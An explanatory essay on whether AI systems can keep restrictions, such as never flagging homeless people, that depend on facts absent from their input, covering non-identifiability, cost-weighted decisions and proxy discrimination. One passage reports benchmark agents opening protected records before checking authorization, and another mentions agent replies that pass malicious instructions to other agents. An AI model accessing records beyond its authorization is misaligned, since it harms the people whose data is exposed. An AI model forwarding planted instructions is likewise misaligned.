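# Can an AI system honor a behavioral restriction defined by context it cannot observe?

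## What does it mean for a restriction to depend on context the system cannot observe?

A behavioral restriction on an AI system is a rule about what the system must not do. Some restrictions depend on facts the system receives, such as a rule that a chatbot must not print a certain word. Others depend on facts it does not receive. For example, a payment agent must not pay a supplier who has failed a background check, or a chatbot must not discuss gambling with a child, even though a text message seldom shows how old its writer is. Anyone who writes such a restriction has to ask whether the system could ever comply with it and what would count as complying.

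Suppose a company that runs security cameras outside an apartment building promises never to flag homeless people. Flagging means raising an alert about a person, vehicle or event for someone else to act on, usually a guard or the police. The example is invented, though some real policies come close to it. On Monday night, a homeless man falls asleep in the building's doorway. On Tuesday night, a resident who is locked out falls asleep in the same spot, in a similar coat, with his face to the wall. The promise rules out an alert on Monday but allows one on Tuesday, even though the camera captures practically the same images on both nights.

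The company in this story is the operator, the organization that deploys the system and makes or inherits the commitment. Housing status is the deciding fact, which determines whether the restriction applies. Homeless people form the forbidden class, the cases in which the commitment rules out the action. Everyone else, including the resident without his keys, belongs to the permitted class.

A system's input is everything it receives when it decides. For a camera system, that means the video frames and the time of day, plus whatever the operator has supplied, such as a written instruction or a list of residents. The part that decides is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It typically computes a score between 0 and 1 and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold set by the operator. Engineers produce the scoring formula by training the program rather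 than by writing the formula by hand. They run the program on thousands of example images that people have labeled "loitering" or "not loitering", compare its scores with the labels, and adjust its internal numbers until the two mostly agree. Chatbots and AI agents are trained by a longer process of the same general kind. Their input is text, images and the results of any other software they call.

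Let *x* be the input and *s* the person's housing status, with *s* = 1 for a homeless person and *s* = 0 for anyone else. The commitment is that the classifier must not flag when *s* = 1. But the classifier computes *f*(*x*), which does not depend directly on *s*, so housing status can affect the decision only through traces it leaves in *x*.

### What the input can reveal

The hidden context leaves more of a trace in some cases than in others. Suppose, for illustration, that over a year the cameras raise 1,000 alerts about people in doorways, and that 300 of those people are homeless. Someone who knows only that an alert went off should put the chance that it concerns a homeless person at 30%. The input can then affect that figure in one of three ways.

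The input can show the deciding fact, which moves the chance to 0 or 100%, or close enough that nobody would dispute it. For example, if the resident tries his electronic key at the door before lying down, and the door reader sends his name to the camera system, the input shows that he lives in the building.

What the system observes can be evidence of the deciding fact without settling it. Bedding and a loaded shopping cart make it more likely that a sleeper is homeless. If 80 of every 100 sleepers with both are homeless, a system that treats all of them as homeless will be right far more often than one that guesses at random, but it will still be wrong about 20 of every 100. Such evidence can support a judgment about what is likely, but a promise that says "never" allows no exceptions.

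The input can also give no evidence, in which case the chance stays at 30% after the system has processed every frame. The case of the man on Monday and the man on Tuesday is slightly different and harder to resolve. The coat and the hour may well be evidence about sleepers in general, but they are the same evidence for both men, so the system cannot use them to tell one from the other.

All of these cases will come up for one camera in an ordinary week, so whether the system can observe homelessness depends on what reaches it on a given night. Skill makes little difference. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance work, describes two versions of a case whose 26 Word documents have identical text. A separate data file records whether a supplier has passed its background checks, and a change in that file alone turns the correct decision from "go" to "rework". The paper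 states that no reader of the Word documents alone, human or model, can get both versions right. A guard watching the doorway through the same camera would have the same problem until she walked over and asked.

### The kinds of fact that decide

Housing status, age, and immigration status are facts about a person that already exist when the system decides. The person knows them, and some office may have them on file. They are missing from the input because nobody has put them there, sometimes for good privacy reasons.

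In companies, the deciding fact is often whether someone has authorization. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) handle this. Each task pairs two simulated companies. For example, an employee might ask an accounts-payable agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient who has passed verification in one company but failed it in the other. The request, policies, tools and all other records are the same, and the agent starts from identical input in all but two of the tasks. To pass a pair, the agent must finish the job where the employee has authorization and do no harm where the employee lacks it, so an agent that always refuses or always obeys will fail. On 100 hard tasks, the best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs.

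Unlike the doorway camera, these agents could look up the deciding fact. But in 78.3% of the violations that Zhao and Lin recorded in the unauthorized companies, an agent opened a protected record before checking whether the employee was entitled to it. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that already had enough evidence. Looking up the deciding fact can therefore itself violate a restriction.

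A requester's purpose is harder to determine than an authorization because there may be no record of it. A resident and a burglar could both ask, "How do I open this lock without the key?" Whether a police search of a camera network is proper also depends on the officer's purpose. The vendor Flock now requires officers to state one, a safeguard that users have easily bypassed in the past, according to ACLU of San Diego's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*.

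Finally, a restriction can depend on what somebody later does with an output. Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, lets outside developers offer apps that read license plates to run a ticketless parking lot or open a private gate. It bars apps that use plate reading to follow vehicles from one property to another. The software converts a picture of a plate into characters in the same way for both kinds of app. Maps of homeless encampments raise the same issue. Sipili (2024), who has been homeless and now works for a housing organization in San José, reports in *Harnessing AI* that city leaders want software that detects encampments so that they can direct services to them. Many advocates, she writes, fear that the same detections will be used for heavy-handed enforcement.

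Later use differs from the other deciding facts because it has not happened yet when the system produces its output. Better records cannot supply it, and even the requester's honest statement of purpose is only a forecast, since a second agency may obtain the data next year. For this reason, the City of San José refused to put its license-plate data into a vendor's shared database rather than try to predict which searches would be improper. Other police agencies could have used the data without the city's approval, perhaps for something the city prohibits, such as investigating a person's immigration status.

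### What would count as keeping the promise

"We never flag homeless people" sounds like one commitment, and people who hear it may take it in at least three ways.

On the outcome reading, the operator keeps the promise only if no member of the forbidden class is flagged for any reason. Most people would probably understand the promise this way. It is also the most demanding reading, because a single alert about the man on Monday breaks the promise, even if nobody at the company could have known he was homeless.

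On the process reading, the operator keeps the promise if neither membership in the forbidden class nor a stand-in for it plays any part in the decision. Ring's rules for Neighbors, an app where residents post about local incidents, are close to this. Ring judges a post about a person by the actions it reports, never by the poster's suspicions, and prohibits users from inferring criminal intent from someone's perceived social or economic level. Under these rules, a post about a homeless man who opens a stranger's car door can stay up, but the poster may not treat his apparent poverty as the reason for concern.

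Under the capability reading, the promise applies to the product rather than to single decisions, and the operator keeps it by not building or offering the function that would single out the forbidden class. The City of San José made this kind of decision when it rejected a vendor's offer of cameras that would identify and track chronically homeless people in public places. The city considered this highly invasive monitoring of people who posed no immediate threat to life or serious threat to property. The camera company Verkada has a narrower restriction, which bars customers from searching footage with terms that relate to race, ethnicity or nationality, as SecurityInfoWatch reported. That restriction is comparatively easy to enforce because the forbidden term appears in the input, but it covers only that term. If a company barred only the word "homeless", a customer could still look for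 homeless people by searching for "tent".

Now go back to Monday. Suppose the system flags anyone who lies in the doorway for more than two minutes, and the operator has never built anything that estimates housing status. The alert about the homeless man breaks the promise on the outcome reading and keeps it on the other two. Over the year, the outcome reading counts 300 violations among the 1,000 alerts, and the process reading may count none. Other designs come apart in other places:

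| What happens | Outcome reading | Process reading | Capability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-minute rule flags the homeless man | Broken | Kept, if the rule is not a stand-in for homelessness | Kept |
| A classifier scores the locked-out resident as "probably homeless" and flags him for it | Kept, since he has a home | Broken | Broken |
| A classifier correctly scores the homeless man as "probably homeless" and suppresses the alert | Kept | Broken | Broken |
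| The operator sells a "find homeless people" search that no customer has used | Kept | Kept | Broken |

In the row about the locked-out resident, the system did what the promise seems meant to prevent, but the operator still kept its promise on the outcome reading because of a mistake about one man's address. An operator that reported only outcomes could count this case as a success.

The process reading also has a weakness, in the words "or a stand-in for it". If the operator chose two minutes because it wanted to know about blocked exits, the rule is about blocked exits and catches homeless people as a side effect. If a manager instead chose two minutes after noticing that it catches mostly homeless people, the rule has become a stand-in, and the promise is broken on the process reading, even though the software and every alert are the same. The unobserved fact here is the manager's reason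 for the rule, which, like the sleeper's address, is not in the footage.

No reading is correct in general. The outcome reading matters more to a man whom a guard wakes at two in the morning, because he is woken whether or not anyone consulted his housing status. The process reading suits an operator, which can control how its system decides far more easily than it can control who is lying in a doorway. Problems arise when the operator intends the process reading and the public understands the restriction as a promise about outcomes.

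### Loitering is visible, homelessness is not

Commercial camera systems already use rules that closely resemble the forbidden class. Joseph Parrillo of Cook Solutions Group, a security company, described one to ATM Marketplace: if a person (not a dog or an object) stays near a cash machine for more than two minutes between certain hours of the night, the system responds with a text message, an alarm or the sprinklers. Software can evaluate every term of that rule from video, using a person detector, a boundary drawn on the picture and a clock.

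Homelessness cannot be defined in pixels because it depends on where else a person could sleep, which an image of them in a doorway does not show. Even loitering is visible only in the sense that someone stays in one place, and the legal offense can require more. A Jacksonville ordinance that the US Supreme Court struck down in 1972 covered people who strolled about without a lawful purpose, which a camera cannot record either.

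Operators write rules about behavior because they can see behavior but not a person's status, such as homelessness, and those rules still affect people with that status. Reuters' *U.S. banks deploy AI to monitor customers, workers amid tech backlash* (2021) described American banks that use camera software to spot people sleeping near cash machines. In the version carried by Cyprus Mail, a security executive at a Southern bank says the bank watches for loitering and often finds people pitching tents under the roof of a drive-through machine. Staff can then play a recording that politely asks them to leave. Brian Karas, a vice president at the video-software company Airship Industries, said that banks which set off sirens or strobe lights on loiterers saw more use of the machines and less vandalism. He added that the companies had not wanted to displace people seeking shelter but felt they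 had to. The software does not need to detect homelessness for any of this, and timing how long someone stays is enough for most of it.

The best-known dispute of this kind began in November 2017, when the San Francisco SPCA, an animal shelter, rented a Knightscope security robot to patrol its parking lot and the surrounding sidewalks. According to San Francisco Business Times' *Security robot that deterred homeless encampments in the Mission gets rebuke* (2017), the shelter wanted to deal with needles, car break-ins and other crime that seemed to come from nearby tent encampments. The robot carried four cameras, and Knightscope advertised alerts about trespassers and people on a "blacklist", but not detection of housing status. The robot alerted human authorities to crimes and did not intervene itself, according to Business Insider's *Robots are being used to deter homeless people from setting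 up camp*.

Jennifer Scarlett, the shelter's president, said that after the patrols began there were no more encampments and fewer break-ins, though she did not claim that the robot was the cause. Once the story spread, the shelter received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism against it, and it gave the robot up. In its defense, Knightscope said the robot "was not brought in to clear the area" of homeless people and was there only to protect the shelter, as Morris (2017) reported in *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry*. *Incident 261* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, describes the same deployment as meant to ward off homeless people.

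Knightscope was talking about why the robot was there, which is close to the process reading, while its critics were talking about who had gone from the sidewalk, which is closer to the outcome reading. Both could be right. The example fits these readings imperfectly because the dispute was more about the robot's presence than its alerts. A 400-pound machine that rolls past every few minutes can move people along without flagging anyone. The city stayed out of the argument about motives. It told the shelter to take the robot off the public sidewalk or get a permit, with a penalty of up to $1,000 a day, and anyone on the street could see whether the shelter had complied.

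Nine years later the same ambiguity appeared at a much larger scale. Flock sells license-plate readers and cameras to police departments and runs the network that connects them, which has more than 120,000 cameras across the United States. An officer who searches the network picks the offense under investigation from a list that includes "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". For *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People*, an investigation for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) obtained records from the police department of Plano, Illinois, a small town whose cameras other departments can search. Officers had searched Plano's cameras more than 1,200 times under that item, usually along with thousands of other cameras. The officers were from all over Illinois, neighboring states and a town in Georgia more than 600 miles away. One search by police in Norcross, Georgia, reached 6,098 camera networks.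 Many of the searches were for a particular vehicle, and others concerned people on foot.

The count is large, and it covers only searches that touched one town's cameras. It is much less clear how many of those searches were for homeless people. Vagrancy is an old legal word for having no settled home or work, and Flock's menu groups it with loitering and juvenile curfew violations in a single item. A log entry records that an officer chose that item, but not whether the person the officer was looking for had somewhere to live. If Plano had promised its residents that nobody would use the town's cameras against homeless people, it could have read all 1,200 entries and still not known how often someone had broken the promise.

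## Why can no rule separate two cases that look identical?

The two nights in the doorway are an example of non-identifiability, where two cases that need different decisions produce the same input. A short proof shows that no rule can get both cases right.

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, proves that software guarding AI agents cannot separate two cases that look identical to it. The software receives a task, the records an agent has retrieved and the agent's proposed reply, and must decide whether the reply is authorized. Authorization may depend on a company policy that appears in none of those texts. Xiao writes *O*(*w*) for the part of a world *w* that the software can observe, and *A*(*w*) for whether the reply is authorized in that world. The proposition covers any two worlds with the same *O* but different *A*.

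For the doorway, let the two worlds be Monday and Tuesday, let *O* be the footage, and suppose the operator wants an alert about anyone in the permitted class who sleeps there. We start with a fixed rule, which always gives the same answer to the same input. Because the footage is the same on both nights, the rule must flag both or neither. If it flags both, it is wrong about the homeless man, and if it flags neither, it is wrong about the resident, so it gets exactly one of the two nights wrong.

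Choosing at random does not improve the rule's average accuracy. Suppose the rule flags this footage with probability *p*. It is right on Monday with probability 1 − *p* and on Tuesday with probability *p*. If the two nights are equally likely, its expected accuracy is ½(1 − *p*) + ½*p*, which is ½ whatever *p* is. Flagging less often reduces mistakes about the homeless man but increases mistakes about the resident by the same amount.

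Xiao also constructed 64 pairs of cases to illustrate the proposition. Within each pair, the task, the retrieved contact details and the proposed reply match byte for byte. Only a separate policy differs, allowing the reply in one case and denying it in the other. A rule that always gives the same answer gets 64 of the 128 cases right, while a rule that consults the policy gets all 128. Both scores follow from how Xiao built the pairs and are not test results from a trained model.

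Even a score of 64 out of 128 overstates how well the constant rule does. If credit went only to pairs with both halves right, as in DEPUTYBENCH, the constant rule would pass none of the 64 pairs, and a fair coin would pass about 16.

### Silence keeps the promise

The operator's promise prohibits only one of the two possible mistakes, flagging the homeless man. A system that never flags anyone makes only the other mistake, failing to flag the resident, so it keeps the promise on the outcome reading without any information about housing. The proof rules out only a system that keeps the promise and also flags the resident.

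This exception is trivial, but people who write restrictions can easily rely on it without considering its drawbacks. An operator that installed cameras to find people in its doorway gets nothing from a system that never raises an alert. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its chatbot Claude to behave, tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. A refusal can deprive people of information or support they need, even when it prevents some misuse.

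### When the odds are uneven

The more permitted cases share an input, the more permitted flags a system loses by staying silent on it. Suppose all 1,000 of the year's alerts, including the 300 about homeless people, come from identical input. A fixed rule can flag all of them or none. Flagging all produces 300 violations, while flagging none produces no violations but 700 lost permitted flags, which are flags on permitted cases that the system gives up to avoid violations.

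Xiao's figure of one half applied to an equally weighted pair. Here the operator can do better by flagging everyone, which is right 700 times in 1,000. But an operator who follows this more accurate rule breaks the promise 300 times.

Flagging half the alerts by coin toss gives a result in between, with about 150 violations and about 350 permitted flags lost. The violation share (the share of all flags that fall on the forbidden class) stays at about 30%, however few alerts the rule flags. An operator that flagged only two of the 1,000 alerts at random would still have about a 51% chance of flagging at least one homeless person.

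To choose between these options, the operator has to compare the two kinds of mistake. Let *q* be the probability that a case belongs to the forbidden class given the input. Let *b* be the benefit of a permitted flag and *L* the loss from a violation, and give staying silent a value of zero. The expected value of a flag is then (1 − *q*)*b* − *qL*, so the rule is to flag when (1 − *q*)*b* exceeds *qL*.

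This is a standard result in decision theory. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general form, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected loss given the example. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a threshold, which is to act when the probability that acting is right is at least the loss from a wrong action divided by the sum of the losses from a wrong action and a wrong omission. In the doorway, that means flagging when 1 − *q* is at least *L*/(*L* + *b*), which is the same rule except that it also flags when the two sides are equal.

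With *q* = 0.3, flagging is worthwhile only if 0.7*b* is greater than 0.3*L*, so *L* has to be below about 2.33*b*. An operator should therefore switch these alerts off if it thinks waking a homeless man is three times as bad as a useful alert is good. If it thinks waking him is only twice as bad, it should send all of them and accept 300 violations. Under a promise of "never", a violation counts as worse than any number of lost alerts, so the operator can flag only where *q* is zero.

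The formula cannot supply *b* and *L*, so someone has to value both on the same scale. This is awkward when the building's owner gets most of the benefit and the man in the doorway bears the loss. When Yamin and colleagues removed one of the two costs from a decision problem, the correct response was to state a probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide. A system lacks the same kind of information if its operator has never decided how bad a violation is.

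The rule also covers restrictions that depend on a requester's purpose, with "answer" in place of "flag". Anthropic asks Claude to imagine that 1,000 different users sent the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. In one example, the message asks which household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Most of the senders are probably curious or worried about safety. The information is easy to find and gives the few malicious senders little help, so Anthropic thinks Claude can probably answer.

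Anthropic wants Claude to decline some other tasks even if only 1 in 1,000 users, or 1 in 1 million, could use them to harm others. It doesn't put numbers on the harms and benefits, but the cost rule implies a ratio between them. Declining at 1 in 1,000 makes sense only if one harmful use does at least as much harm as 999 legitimate uses do good. At 1 in 1 million, the figure is 999,999. Anthropic would also let Claude carry out some tasks when most of the people asking mean harm, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. Under the cost rule, this makes sense only if one harmful use does less harm than one legitimate use does good (*L* < *b*).

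### What a cue is worth

Real inputs are seldom all alike. Suppose some of the sleepers in the doorway have a large backpack beside them, and that a backpack appears with 80% of the homeless sleepers and 20% of the others. The 1,000 alerts then fall into two groups:

| Input | Alerts | Homeless | Others | *q* | Flagging pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 380 | 240 | 140 | 63.2% | *L* is below 0.58*b* |
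| No backpack | 620 | 60 | 560 | 9.7% | *L* is below 9.33*b* |
| All alerts together | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% | *L* is below 2.33*b* |

Although 80% of homeless sleepers have a backpack, only 63% of sleepers with a backpack are homeless, because the permitted class, sleepers who are not homeless, is larger.

If the operator suppresses every alert that shows a backpack, 620 flags remain, of which 60 (9.7%) are violations. Compared with flagging everyone, the operator avoids 240 violations and loses 140 permitted flags. This is the best policy when *L* is between 0.58*b* and 9.33*b*. Flagging everyone is better below that range, and flagging nobody is better above it.

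The cue can make a large difference. At *L* = 5*b*, an operator that could not see backpacks would do best to flag nobody and would gain nothing. With the cue, it gains 560*b* from permitted flags and loses 300*b* to violations, a net gain of 260*b*.

*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) restates Blackwell's 1953 theorem that, in every decision problem, a decision maker who updates beliefs correctly does at least as well with a more informative signal as with a garbled version of it. Footage with the backpacks blurred out is a garbled version of the original, so removing the blur cannot hurt an operator that uses the cue well.

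Real systems may not use evidence well. Yamin and colleagues gave six small language models evidence about an event and asked how likely the event was, then presented the same evidence with costs attached. Before training on the task, the models changed their probabilities when the costs were added and chose actions that their stated probabilities did not support. Training on worked examples made them considerably more consistent.

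Even a system that used the cue perfectly could not distinguish the 60 homeless people without backpacks from the 560 other people without backpacks. Another cue might divide that group further, but for any group that still mixes the two classes, the operator must still choose between violations and lost permitted flags. Suppressing alerts because of a backpack also makes a stand-in for homelessness part of the decision, which breaks the promise on the process reading.

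### Why a larger model does not help

A better classifier can estimate *q* more accurately, but it cannot remove the operator's 60 remaining violations because it cannot distinguish between two people who produce the same input.

*Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) separates the two sources of error. Suppose a model predicts a probability *m* that a sleeper is homeless. Score the prediction by the squared difference between *m* and the truth, counting 1 for homeless and 0 for not, so that a lower score is better. Over many cases with the same input, the average score is

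*q*(1 − *q*) + (*m* − *q*)².

Only the second term depends on the model. For the 1,000 identical alerts, a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. The best possible model predicts 30% every time and scores 0.21. Adding the backpack to the input lowers the best possible score to about 0.14, because the two groups have different values of *q*.

Moving the threshold does not help either. Identical inputs receive identical scores, so any threshold lets through all of them or none. When inputs differ but carry little evidence of the deciding fact, a new threshold mostly trades one kind of error for the other. Xiao found this with DonkeyRail, a classifier trained to detect AI agents' replies that pass a malicious instruction to other agents. It measures how closely a reply's wording matches the records the agent retrieved, but not whether the user asked for a quotation. For one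 agent model, it caught 11 of 19 replies that spread the instruction and wrongly flagged 70 of 192 legitimate ones. With a stricter threshold, it wrongly flagged only 15 legitimate replies but caught only 1 of the 19 that spread the instruction.

A similar limit applies to collecting more data of the same kind. In *Statistics in the Age of AI*, Sosa and Betancourt (2026) consider two states of the world that produce the same distribution of data at every sample size but differ in the quantity to be estimated. They prove that no method can converge on the right answer in both. The proof places an interval around each right answer, small enough that the two do not overlap. A method that worked in both worlds would have to land in each interval with a probability approaching 1. But because the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so does the estimate, and its probabilities of landing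 in two separate intervals cannot add up to more than 1. They conclude that more data from the same source cannot solve the problem, and neither can a more complex model, a longer search or a more capable AI.

Their result applies even to *q*. Two buildings could have statistically identical footage even though 30% of the sleepers are homeless at one and 50% at the other. An operator could not work out which building it had, even from ten years of video. Someone would have to find out where at least some of the sleepers live. Training on those answers could at best give the model the right value of *q*, and the model still could not tell whether the person in the doorway tonight is homeless.

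A difference between two nights of video is useful only if it is associated with housing status. No two nights match pixel for pixel, because headlights pass and the sensor adds noise, but those differences are not associated with housing status. A larger model can help by detecting a cue in the footage that a smaller one missed, such as worn shoes, but only up to the limit set by the footage. It may be hard to know in advance how close a given system already is to that limit.

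### When the input changes

No rule can separate two cases if its input lacks the fact that distinguishes them, though that fact may be easy to find out by other means. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. Every training example comes from a place where the labels are unrelated to the coin, while the question concerns another place, where the label is the result of the toss. After a million training examples the chance of heads is still 50%, but one observation from the other place reveals the result.

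Housing status can work the same way. Another thousand hours of footage would leave the operator's estimate at 30%, but the man on Monday could simply tell the operator whether he has housing.

Xiao therefore calls the condition behind the proposition "informational". It holds only while the deciding fact is missing from the input, so a trusted policy, a recipient's credentials or an adequate description of the task can remove it by supplying that fact. The rule that got all 128 cases right needed the policy but no extra intelligence.

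Extra information helps a rule separate the two cases only if it differs between them. A door reader that recorded the resident's key only on Tuesday would distinguish the two nights, but a second camera filming the same coat from across the street would not.

It also has to be correct. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a two-world argument to prove that a valid digital signature cannot establish that the signed statement is true. If the signer was mistaken in one world and right in the other, a program that checks the signature receives the same bytes in both. A list of residents has the same weakness. If the manager forgot to add the man who locked himself out on Tuesday, the system finds no match on either night, and the two inputs are identical again.

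## Does withholding the characteristic from the system keep the commitment?

The simplest way to act on the promise is to leave housing status out of the system. The operator creates no database column for it, asks its labelers not to record it, and trains the classifier on footage alone. The operator can then truthfully tell the public that the system holds no data on who is homeless. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, or fairness through blindness. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes it as the typical way lenders keep race and sex out of their decisions.

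Withholding housing status changes almost nothing in the doorway case, because the cameras never received it. The system still raises 300 alerts a year about homeless people, which breaks the promise on the outcome reading. Withholding does more on the process reading, since it prevents the system from using housing status directly, but the system can still use stand-ins.

### Redundant encoding

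A characteristic is redundantly encoded when someone can recover it from other data after the operator has withheld it. Such an encoding can affect decisions even if nobody is aware of it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, list discrimination based on redundant encoding among the practices that a fair system should prevent. In this practice, a decision maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice, which defeats fairness through blindness. In their example, a Facebook user deletes the fields for sex and "interested in". An informal study had already found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends could predict whether he was interested in men.

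The best-known historical case is redlining, in which lenders refused or limited services to whole neighborhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of color. A lender can do this knowing only an applicant's address. Dwork and colleagues also describe a broader practice, in which a business cuts off a segment of the population where the protected group is overrepresented, even if it is not a majority.

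Barocas and Selbst (2016) explain in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* why it is hard to delete every fact that can sort people by race or sex. Those facts can also be the best predictors of something an employer may legitimately care about, so deleting them all would make the prediction much less useful.

A backpack can serve as a proxy for an address, since it raises the chance that a person sleeping in the doorway is homeless from 30% to 63%. Suppose that worn shoes and several layers of coats are, like backpacks, four times as common among homeless sleepers as among the others, and that the three cues occur independently within each group. Any two of them together raise the chance to 87%, and all three raise it to 96%. An operator that noticed the backpacks and blurred them would still have the shoes and coats in its footage.

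Written text carries similar traces. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), whom Sharma cites, found that language models assign worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. This also matters for restrictions based on a user's purpose, because a chatbot that has to guess why someone wants to open a lock could treat dialect as evidence of bad intent, even if the operator never gave it a field for race.

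### When a stand-in plays a part in the decision

Redundant encoding means that a system could recover the characteristic, which is different from showing that it does. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define what they call proxy use by looking at the values a program computes on the way to its decision. A program has proxy use of a characteristic if one of these intermediate values meets two conditions:

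- **Association:** the value and the characteristic predict each other.
- **Influence:** changing the value, with everything else held fixed, can change the decision.

For a small example, suppose that all 300 homeless sleepers have bedding and none of the other 700 do. Half of each class lies down before midnight and half after. A guard is on duty until midnight, and nobody reads the alerts that arrive later. The operator could use any of these rules:

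| Rule | Flags | Flags on homeless people | Proxy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone who has bedding | 300 | 300 (100%) | Yes |
| Flag everyone who lies down before midnight | 500 | 150 (30%) | No |
| Flag people with bedding before midnight and people without it afterwards | 500 | 150 (30%) | Yes |

The midnight rule passes because the hour influences the decision but is not associated with housing status. It passes even though bedding is clearly visible to the camera, because the program doesn't use it.

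The rule that switches at midnight produces the same totals, so an auditor who compared only those totals would find nothing wrong. But bedding affects every decision it makes, and the guard wakes only homeless people. Datta and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a bank uses zip codes to favor white applicants, then hides the pattern by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing.

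Association has to run in both directions because a ban on everything that predicts housing status would rule out most trained models. With enough inputs, a program can predict almost any characteristic. A whole video frame may reveal that a man is homeless, but knowing that he is homeless does not let anyone predict what the frame looks like. The frame is therefore not a proxy under this definition, though a value computed from it, such as "bedding present", can be.

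Real cues are rarely perfect, so Datta and colleagues also give a version with degrees. For an intermediate value *X* and a characteristic *Z*, the association is

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It equals 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for an unrelated value. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when the program swaps one person's value for that of another person chosen at random. If the operator flags exactly those sleepers who have a backpack, the backpack's association with homelessness is about 0.15 and its influence is about 0.47. Whether this counts as proxy use depends on the minimum that someone sets for each number. With a minimum association of 0.1 it does, and with 0.2 it does not.

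It may seem odd that the definition looks inside the program at all. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can meet four requirements, each of which sounds reasonable:

1. A program that is influenced by the characteristic itself has proxy use.
2. Replacing the characteristic with a perfect predictor of it does not remove the proxy use.
3. Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
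4. A program whose inputs are all unrelated to the characteristic has no proxy use.

The requirements conflict when a proxy cancels out. Let *s* be housing status and let *b* be 1 for a sleeper with bedding. In the example, *b* always equals *s*. Suppose a program computes the hour plus *b* minus *s*. Housing status influences the formula, so the program has proxy use. Under the second requirement, the program still has proxy use if *s* is replaced with *b*. But it now computes the hour plus *b* minus *b*, which is just the hour, and the hour is unrelated to housing. Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by examining the steps of the program as written, so two programs that send identical alerts can differ in proxy use.

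That works well for decision trees and regression formulas, whose parts a computer can list and test. It is much harder for neural networks that analyze video, where a concept such as bedding may be spread over thousands of internal numbers. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that many weak proxies can together have a strong influence, and that their search can miss them because it tests single expressions.

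Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram of which facts affect which others. In their definition, a predictor *R* has no proxy discrimination based on a proxy *P* if

Pr(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = Pr(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′)) for all values *p* and *p*′.

The "do" stands for an intervention. In the doorway, it would mean putting a backpack beside every sleeper, then taking all the backpacks away, and checking whether the alerts change. This test needs no access to the program's code, but someone has to draw the graph and name the proxy first. Kilbertus and colleagues also allow for a "resolving variable", which the characteristic affects in a way that people accept as fair. Lying in a doorway for two minutes could be classed as either a proxy or a resolving variable. That choice determines whether the operator's rule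 discriminates, and it can't be settled from the footage.

*What Is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys competing definitions based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions. The two-minute rule could be a proxy under some of these definitions but not others. Time spent lying down is statistically related to homelessness and has a causal effect on the alert, but whether the rule is a proxy by intention depends on the manager's reason for choosing two minutes. An operator that promises "no proxies" should say which definition it means.

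### How much a feature reveals

Sharma's paper offers a test of proxy capacity, which is how well someone could reconstruct a characteristic from a feature. An operator can run the test before a model uses the feature. The test divides the feature's values into regions, such as ten equal groups from lowest to highest, computes the share of group members in each region, and compares the highest share with a threshold. An average over all regions would miss a feature that reveals the characteristic with near certainty for a few people but gives no information about it for most.

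The threshold depends on how common the group is. Let π be the group's share of the whole population, and let *B* be the strength of evidence that the operator considers too much. *B* is a Bayes factor: a value of 4 means that the observation is four times as likely for a member as for a non-member. The threshold is

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π).

A fixed cutoff would treat groups unequally. To reach a 95% share, a feature would need a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population but about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

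In the doorway, π is 30% and the backpack has a Bayes factor of 4, which raises the probability to 63%. Sharma uses *B* = 19 and *B* = 3 in separate examples. At *B* = 19, the threshold is 89%, and the backpack is well below it. At *B* = 3, the threshold is 56%, and the backpack is a proxy. Sharma leaves the choice of *B* to the practitioner. Lenders have already agreed to accept some features that carry evidence of group membership, such as credit scores, and the Bayes factors of those features can serve as reference points.

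Sharma first tried the test on simulated data in which group membership jumped within a narrow band of one feature's values. In the strongest version, membership peaked at 91%, yet the ordinary correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02. In a census dataset, the test picked out birthplaces such as China, India and Vietnam as revealing that a person was Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information, a common average measure, scored birth in the United States above all of them. One weakness of that measure is that it also rises when a value makes membership less likely.

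Companies usually delete a feature that reveals too much. Sharma instead trained a second model to shift each person's value for that feature, based on their other features, so that no region stands out as much. On simulated data, this reduced the highest share by 35% to 72%. Where the feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy the original had added.

The gains were smaller in absolute terms on real data. In California census records, people without a high-school diploma were disproportionately likely to be in the category "some other race". Deleting education from a model that predicts income lowered its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, from 0.896 to 0.887. The adjusted versions avoided about half to nine-tenths of that loss, and those that hid more avoided less of it.

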